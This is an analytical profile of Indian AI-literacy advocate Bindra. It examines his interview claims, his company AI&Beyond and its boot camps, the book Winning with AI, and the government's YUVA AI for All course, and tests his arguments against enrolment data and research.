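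In the Carnegie interview he put less weight on building an Indian model and more on getting AI to people. He guessed that over 80 per cent of Indians did not know generative AI existed, though he admitted he had no real figures. He thought they could start using it as they had digital payments, through applications on the phones they already owned, without needing to know what the technology was called. This is a more practical version of JanAI, since it would work with whichever models were best and cheapest.

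He also wanted the government to treat AI as a national mission. India already has an IndiaAI Mission, and Ranjan pointed out that developing talent is one of its seven parts. Bindra meant something larger, and cited the Green Revolution, digital public infrastructure and population control as missions that had worked. Population control is an unfortunate example, because in the mid-1970s the Indian government pursued it partly by pressuring and forcing millions of people into sterilisation, which shows what officials may do to meet a national target.

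### Indian attitudes to AI

Surveys regularly find Indians among the most optimistic people in the world about AI. Bindra attributes this partly to India's young population, which is used to digital public services. He also thinks Indians have less to lose than people in rich countries, and so "grasp at anything new" that might improve their lives. The same surveys found that Indians had little concern about AI ethics. Bindra thought this had "perversely" helped India build its digital identity system and pay welfare straight into bank accounts, which he thought would have met more resistance elsewhere.

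These claims are hard to reconcile with other things he said in the interview. If four in five Indians have never heard of generative AI, a survey about it can only reflect the connected and mostly better-off minority who have. When Ranjan asked what kept that minority from using AI, Bindra said the biggest barrier was fear, including fear of deepfakes and of losing control of their data. People with those fears care about AI ethics, even if they would not use the phrase. He was more careful about adoption, saying that the surveys were not authoritative and that it was still unclear whether Indian enthusiasm had led to much use at work.

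### Deepfakes, copyright and regulation

Bindra opposes a single general law on AI because he thinks no law could cover everything. He would rather governments identify "known evils" and regulate each one strictly, beginning with deepfakes, which are realistic images, audio and video faked with AI. He also wants a public campaign, like those against smoking, and better detection tools, though he expects forgers to keep catching up with the tools. He thinks people overrate the effect of deepfakes on politics. Many circulated before India's last general election, and he said that surveys afterwards found they had changed few voters' minds. Those findings are somewhat reassuring about elections, but they have little bearing on fraud or fake sexual images, which can ruin someone's life without fooling the wider public.

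Bindra told Ranjan that India had no specific regulation of deepfakes and that he believed the authorities used the Copyright Act to punish them, adding that he was not a lawyer. The first claim was out of date, because India had amended its information technology rules to deal with synthetic media in February 2026, three months before the interview came out. Platforms now have to label such material and remove unlawful content much faster than before. He was probably also wrong about the Copyright Act, since the Information Technology Act covers impersonation and obscene images and so fits most deepfakes better. But the new rules mainly put duties on platforms. Bindra seems to want a separate and severe penalty for people who make deepfakes, and he could reasonably say that India still lacks one.

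His case for narrow laws is strongest where everyone already agrees on the harm. It is weaker for dangers nobody has seen yet, because by the time a danger is a known evil, it has already hurt people. Waiting that long may be acceptable for deepfakes, but it would be a poor way to deal with the loss of control that some researchers fear, which Bindra did not discuss.

Bindra expects technology to "win" on copyright because he cannot see how anyone would stop AI companies from training models on other people's work. He predicts that the large AI companies will share revenue with the large publishers, and that models will increasingly cite their sources, as some already do. He argues that all knowledge builds on earlier knowledge, and that a scholar who draws on a hundred papers does nothing wrong as long as the scholar cites them. He thinks the result would satisfy neither side but would be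 fairer than the present arrangement.

Revenue sharing may well work for newspapers and record companies, which can afford lawyers and have large catalogues to sell. An illustrator whose style a model has absorbed has much less to bargain with. Citation will help even less, because a chatbot usually cites pages it has just looked up, which doesn't show which works in its training data shaped the answer. Citation doesn't settle the legal question either, since crediting an author deals with plagiarism, and the authors now in court mostly complain that AI companies copied their work without permission or payment.

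## AI&Beyond and the teaching of AI literacy

People used to ask Bindra what they should do about AI, and he had no good answer. He says in Ranjan and Bindra that he found one in the idea of AI literacy, by which he means the ability to work with AI regardless of the tool. In September 2024 he and Anuj Magazine launched AI&Beyond to teach it.

### The company and its boot camps

Magazine is the more technical of the two founders. In *Winning with AI*, a review of the pair's book, Modi writes that he worked at the software companies Quark, McAfee and Citrix and at the retailer Walmart, and is now AI&Beyond's chief technology officer, with Bindra as chief executive. An instructor biography on AISECT Learn's *Yuva AI For All* credits him with 16 US patents.

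AI&Beyond sells mainly to organisations. Its launch announcement, published in The Week as *Introducing 'AI Beyond' Created to Spread AI Literacy Across Industries*, listed a Generative AI Bootcamp, an Ethics Bootcamp, workshops, webinars, consulting, and briefings for senior managers on subjects such as cybersecurity and quantum computing. The founders said their attention to ethics set the company apart, and the Ethics Bootcamp gave Bindra an obvious way to use his Cambridge degree. They took the name from *Beyond a Boundary*, C.L.R. James's book about cricket and society, and adapted its best-known question: "What do they know of AI, who only AI know?"

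Bindra said in 2026 that the boot camps last four or five hours, while *Winning with AI: Your Guide to AI Literacy* (Bindra and Magazine, 2025) gives a range from three hours to a full day. Participants try several AI tools and then use some of them on problems from their own work. The company adapts each session to the participants' industry and job, so someone in human resources at a cement company gets a very different boot camp from someone at a bank.

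This is sensible, because people soon drop a new tool if they can't see how it would help them on an ordinary working day. It is less clear whether half a day is enough. Bindra and Magazine write that participants start using AI as a "second brain" almost immediately, but the two teachers saw this during the session, when everyone had set the time aside and had help at hand. Their observation is little evidence of what the same people do three months later.

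Bindra teaches students differently because many of them already use AI more than executives do. At Ashoka University, a liberal arts university near Delhi where he is a visiting professor, students have to build something for their exam. Humanities students do this by "vibe coding", describing a program in ordinary English and letting AI write it. Bindra told Ranjan that a couple of students with almost no sight were among those who succeeded. A working program is better evidence of learning than a participant's enthusiasm, though it doesn't show how well the student could judge or repair what the AI wrote.

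### Literacy, training and the three laws

Bindra distinguishes AI literacy from training, which he describes as someone telling you to open Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, and click on the menu on the left. He compares literacy to knowing the grammar of a language, because a person who can read English can pick up any English novel without taking a course on it. When Ranjan suggested that literacy was less about the tools than about how AI works, Bindra disagreed and said it was about the tools, just not a single tool.

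He has a point, because some skills do carry over from one chatbot to the next, such as giving it enough background, breaking up a large task, checking the answer and knowing which documents not to upload. These skills are also more useful than knowing where a menu is, since it may move next month.

The comparison with reading makes AI sound more stable than it is. AI tools change within months, while written English barely changes in a reader's lifetime. A tool that does one task very well may also fail at another that looks much the same. A good user knows where a particular model tends to go wrong, and has to relearn some of that with each new one. Bindra also likes to say that nobody trained us to use the internet and we became literate about it anyway. That is true, but it weakens the case for the teaching his company offers.

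He sums up his case in three "laws" of AI literacy. The first is that everyone needs to be AI-literate, though not everyone needs to be an expert. The second is that literacy will come to mean reading, writing, arithmetic and the use of AI. The third is that spending on AI by companies, governments and schools will achieve little unless people are literate enough to use it. The term "law" overstates what are a recommendation, a prediction about language and a claim about investment. Only the third is easy to check against evidence, and it is also the most likely to persuade a company to book a boot camp.

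### *Winning with AI*

*Winning with AI*, a 312-page beginner's book that Juggernaut published in 2025, says that readers need two "senses". A direction sense means keeping up with what is happening in AI and how it may change their work. An execution sense means being able to use the tools, and the book divides it into five steps: reads, writes, adds, thinks and does. Each letter of each word stands for a skill, making 25 in all. The D in "reads", for example, is document summarisation.

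Bindra's own example of a literate worker is a recruiter who automates the hiring process with Lovable or Emergent, tools that build software from a plain description, without going to the IT department. That belongs to the last step, but the whole framework fits the same job. Suppose the recruiter has 200 applications for a sales post:

- **Reads** is about taking in information. The recruiter asks AI to summarise the applications, translate a reference written in Marathi and find out what similar jobs pay.
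- **Writes** is about producing things. AI drafts the job advertisement, the replies to candidates and a short presentation for the sales manager.
- **Adds** is about analysis. The recruiter gives AI the records of past hires, with the names removed, and asks which advertisements brought in people who stayed.
- **Thinks** treats AI as a partner in an argument. The recruiter asks it to attack the assumption that the post needs a degree, and then to suggest interview questions that would test for the same ability.
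- **Does** hands over the work itself. An AI agent collects applications, books interviews, sends reminders and tells the recruiter when something needs a decision.

A clumsy job advertisement is easy to fix, but an agent that screens out candidates can treat hundreds of people unfairly before anyone notices. When Cambridge launched the course Bindra took, one of the examples mentioned was hiring software that marked down women. If a recruiter bypasses the IT department, there may also be nobody left to ask where the applicants' personal data is going.

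The book discusses privacy and the need to check what AI produces, but none of its five steps is about deciding when not to use AI. Its general advice is to "invite AI to the table every time", which is good encouragement for a nervous beginner but poor advice for a recruiter about to automate rejections.

The steps also work better as a memory aid than as a sequence. Editing text comes under "reads" and human resources under "thinks", apparently to supply the E and the H in the acronyms. Readers may take the core chapters in whatever order suits their jobs, which would make little sense if each step depended on the one before.

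The reviews were friendly. Modi, a journalist and literary critic writing in Business Standard, thought the authors were "brilliant at demystifying their subject" and liked their calm. He complained that a book about teams of people and AI agents contained so little about friendship, mentoring and other human ties at work. In *Winning with AI*, a mostly descriptive review for DQINDIA, Singh wrote that the book concentrated on principles and frameworks so that its methods would outlast particular tools.

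Bindra was less sure about that a year after publication. He told Ranjan that some of the book was "dated already" and that its successor might add two or three steps, for skills such as making, drawing and orchestrating. Orchestrating was already in the book, as the O in "does", so one of its 25 skills may become a whole step. Adding steps is a reasonable response to progress in AI agents, but it undermines the book's promise that reading it from start to finish "will make you 100 per cent AI-literate". If the grammar needs new chapters every year, literacy is closer to the regular retraining that Bindra wanted to distinguish it from.

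The authors used AI for research, outlining, drafting and editing, and told readers where they had used it. A note at the end of the introduction credits ChatGPT. Six years earlier, the chapter written by software in Bindra's first book had been a novelty.

### YUVA AI for All

AI&Beyond has reached far more people through the Indian government than it could through boot camps. IndiaAI's *YUVA AI for ALL Course*, a page from the national AI mission, names Bindra and Magazine as the creators of a free introductory course for the whole country (*yuva* means youth). The government launched the 4.5-hour, self-paced course in November 2025, according to *Empowering India's Skill Ecosystem* (2026), a briefing from its press office, PIB. In January 2026 ministers launched a National AI Literacy Program centred on the course, according to the Ministry of Electronics & IT's *YUVA AI for All a significant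 step towards democratising access to AI* (2026).

The six modules cover what AI is, how it works, using it to learn and create, using it to think and plan, ethics, and the future. The middle of the course follows the book fairly closely. Ethics gets its own module, which is an improvement on the five steps. FutureSkills Prime's *Yuva AI for All*, the official course page, invites anyone who can read and write, including farmers and homemakers. The Coursera version, IndiaAI's *YUVA AI for ALL*, has 11 assignments and is estimated to take nine hours, so a learner who does the exercises may need twice the official time.

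In the May 2026 interview, Bindra said he believed that "close to half a million people" had registered. PIB put enrolment at 8.527 million on 8 July, about 17 times as many. He may have remembered an early figure or one that left out some of the platforms, and enrolment may also have grown quickly between the interview and July.

FutureSkills Prime had about 3.3 million registered users across all its courses, according to PIB, and Coursera showed only about 50,000 enrolments in June. More than five million people must therefore have enrolled elsewhere, most likely on the government's training systems, iGOT Karmayogi for civil servants and DIKSHA for schools and teachers, which also offer the course. If so, many of them may have signed up because an employer or a school told them to.

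Either way, enrolment far exceeded the one million learners that the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, had hoped for within a year, and was close to the ten million cited in News On AIR's *Government launches YUVA AI for ALL free national AI learning course*. It was only about 0.6 per cent of the population.

Enrolling takes a minute or two, and PIB gave no figure for how many people finished. Completion rates vary widely across other government courses. In Skilling for AI Readiness, a separate AI programme for schools, 190,274 students had enrolled by March 2026 and 25,593 of them, or 13 per cent, had earned a certificate, according to KNN India's *AI Skilling Gains Momentum As SOAR Enrolment Crosses 1.9 Lakh Mark* (2026). The rate for teachers was slightly lower. TelecomLive's *Only 13% of 2.3 lakh enrolled learners in govt's AI courses certified* reported that officials said such rates were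 normal for free online courses. On SWAYAM, a large platform for online courses, certificates equalled about 9 per cent of enrolments, based on figures in PIB's *Empowered Youth, Stronger Nation* (2026). But PIB's *Empowering Youth, Transforming India* (2026) counted 150 million completions from 191 million enrolments on DIKSHA, or 79 per cent.

At those rates, between about 800,000 and 6.7 million people would complete YUVA AI for All. The course is much shorter than the 15-hour modules in the schools programme, which should help more people finish. A figure near the top of the range would be most plausible if most learners came through employers and schools that expected them to finish.

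People can finish the course without learning much from it. Of the 208 people who had reviewed it on Coursera, 85 per cent gave it five stars, but people who dislike a free course usually stop watching without leaving a review. A short test before and after the course would show what students had learned, and a follow-up survey could show whether they used it.

The course may also miss the people who most need it. Bindra admitted he had taught executives and students but never shopkeepers or rickshaw drivers. He could only speculate about how to reach them, but thought speech and translation would help. The ministry planned versions in 11 Indian languages. Bindra said that Sarvam, an Indian AI company, was translating the videos into 12, though he didn't know whether the translations were out yet.

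### Does literacy make AI pay?

Bindra's main evidence that AI investments fail without literacy is what he called a "famous MIT NANDA study", which he said had found that 95 per cent of generative AI start-ups don't scale. The 2025 report from MIT's Project NANDA was actually about generative AI projects inside companies, and its headline was that 95 per cent of them had produced no measurable return. (Carnegie's transcript is AI-generated, so "startups" could be the software's mistake.)

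The number is less reliable than its fame suggests. The researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior managers and reviewed about 300 publicly known projects, but they did not sample companies at random. Many of the projects were also new, and a tool can save people time without the benefit showing up in the accounts.

The report's explanation is a bigger problem for Bindra than its sample. The report mainly blamed the tools, which didn't remember feedback or adapt to how a company worked. It also found that employees at most of the companies already used personal chatbots for work. These employees had learned to use AI without much help but lacked a company system worth using.

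Short courses can even backfire. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023) tested several hundred management consultants on a set of tasks, giving some GPT-4 alone and others GPT-4 with a brief introduction to using it well. The introduction helped a little on work that suited the model. On a problem chosen because GPT-4 tended to get it wrong, the consultants who had the introduction did worse than those who had only the model. AI has improved greatly since then, so the size of the effect may be out of date, but a lesson that makes people confident with AI can still make them less inclined to check it.

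Bindra's belief in AI literacy comes mostly from what he sees in companies. Three years after ChatGPT, he said, awareness was high but adoption was still "abysmally low" despite companies' efforts. He and Magazine also think office workers have much to gain. In the extract that Outlook Business published, they cite Microsoft research that 57 per cent of a typical corporate working day goes on emails, meetings and chats. They say their own productivity rose several times over when they became entrepreneurs, but they attribute this to having fewer meetings, which an employer could arrange without AI.

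Bindra's explanation of why people are slow to adopt AI points to remedies besides teaching. He told Ranjan that people feel overwhelmed by the hype, and a good boot camp could well help with that. But he also said that many use free tools, which make more mistakes and lack features, and won't pay for better ones. Their employers could solve that by buying the better tools.

Employees may have another reason to hold back, which Bindra did not mention. His book promises that a professional equipped with AI will do the work of three colleagues. Employees who hear this from a trainer hired by their employer may reasonably worry that those colleagues will lose their jobs, and avoid showing how much they can do with AI. Teaching AI literacy won't change that unless the company also says what it will do with the time saved.

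His hopes for JanAI are also in tension with the claim that everyone must become AI literate. If most Indians can take up AI through simple phone applications, good design will have achieved much of what he expects from literacy. People would still need to know when to distrust an answer, but that is a smaller and cheaper thing to teach than 25 skills.

Bindra sells AI literacy training, so he has a commercial reason to blame low adoption on a lack of training. He may still be right, and he has put a version of the training into a free national course. His claim would be fairly easy to test. A large client could send half its teams to a boot camp now and the other half six months later, and compare the two groups' work in between.
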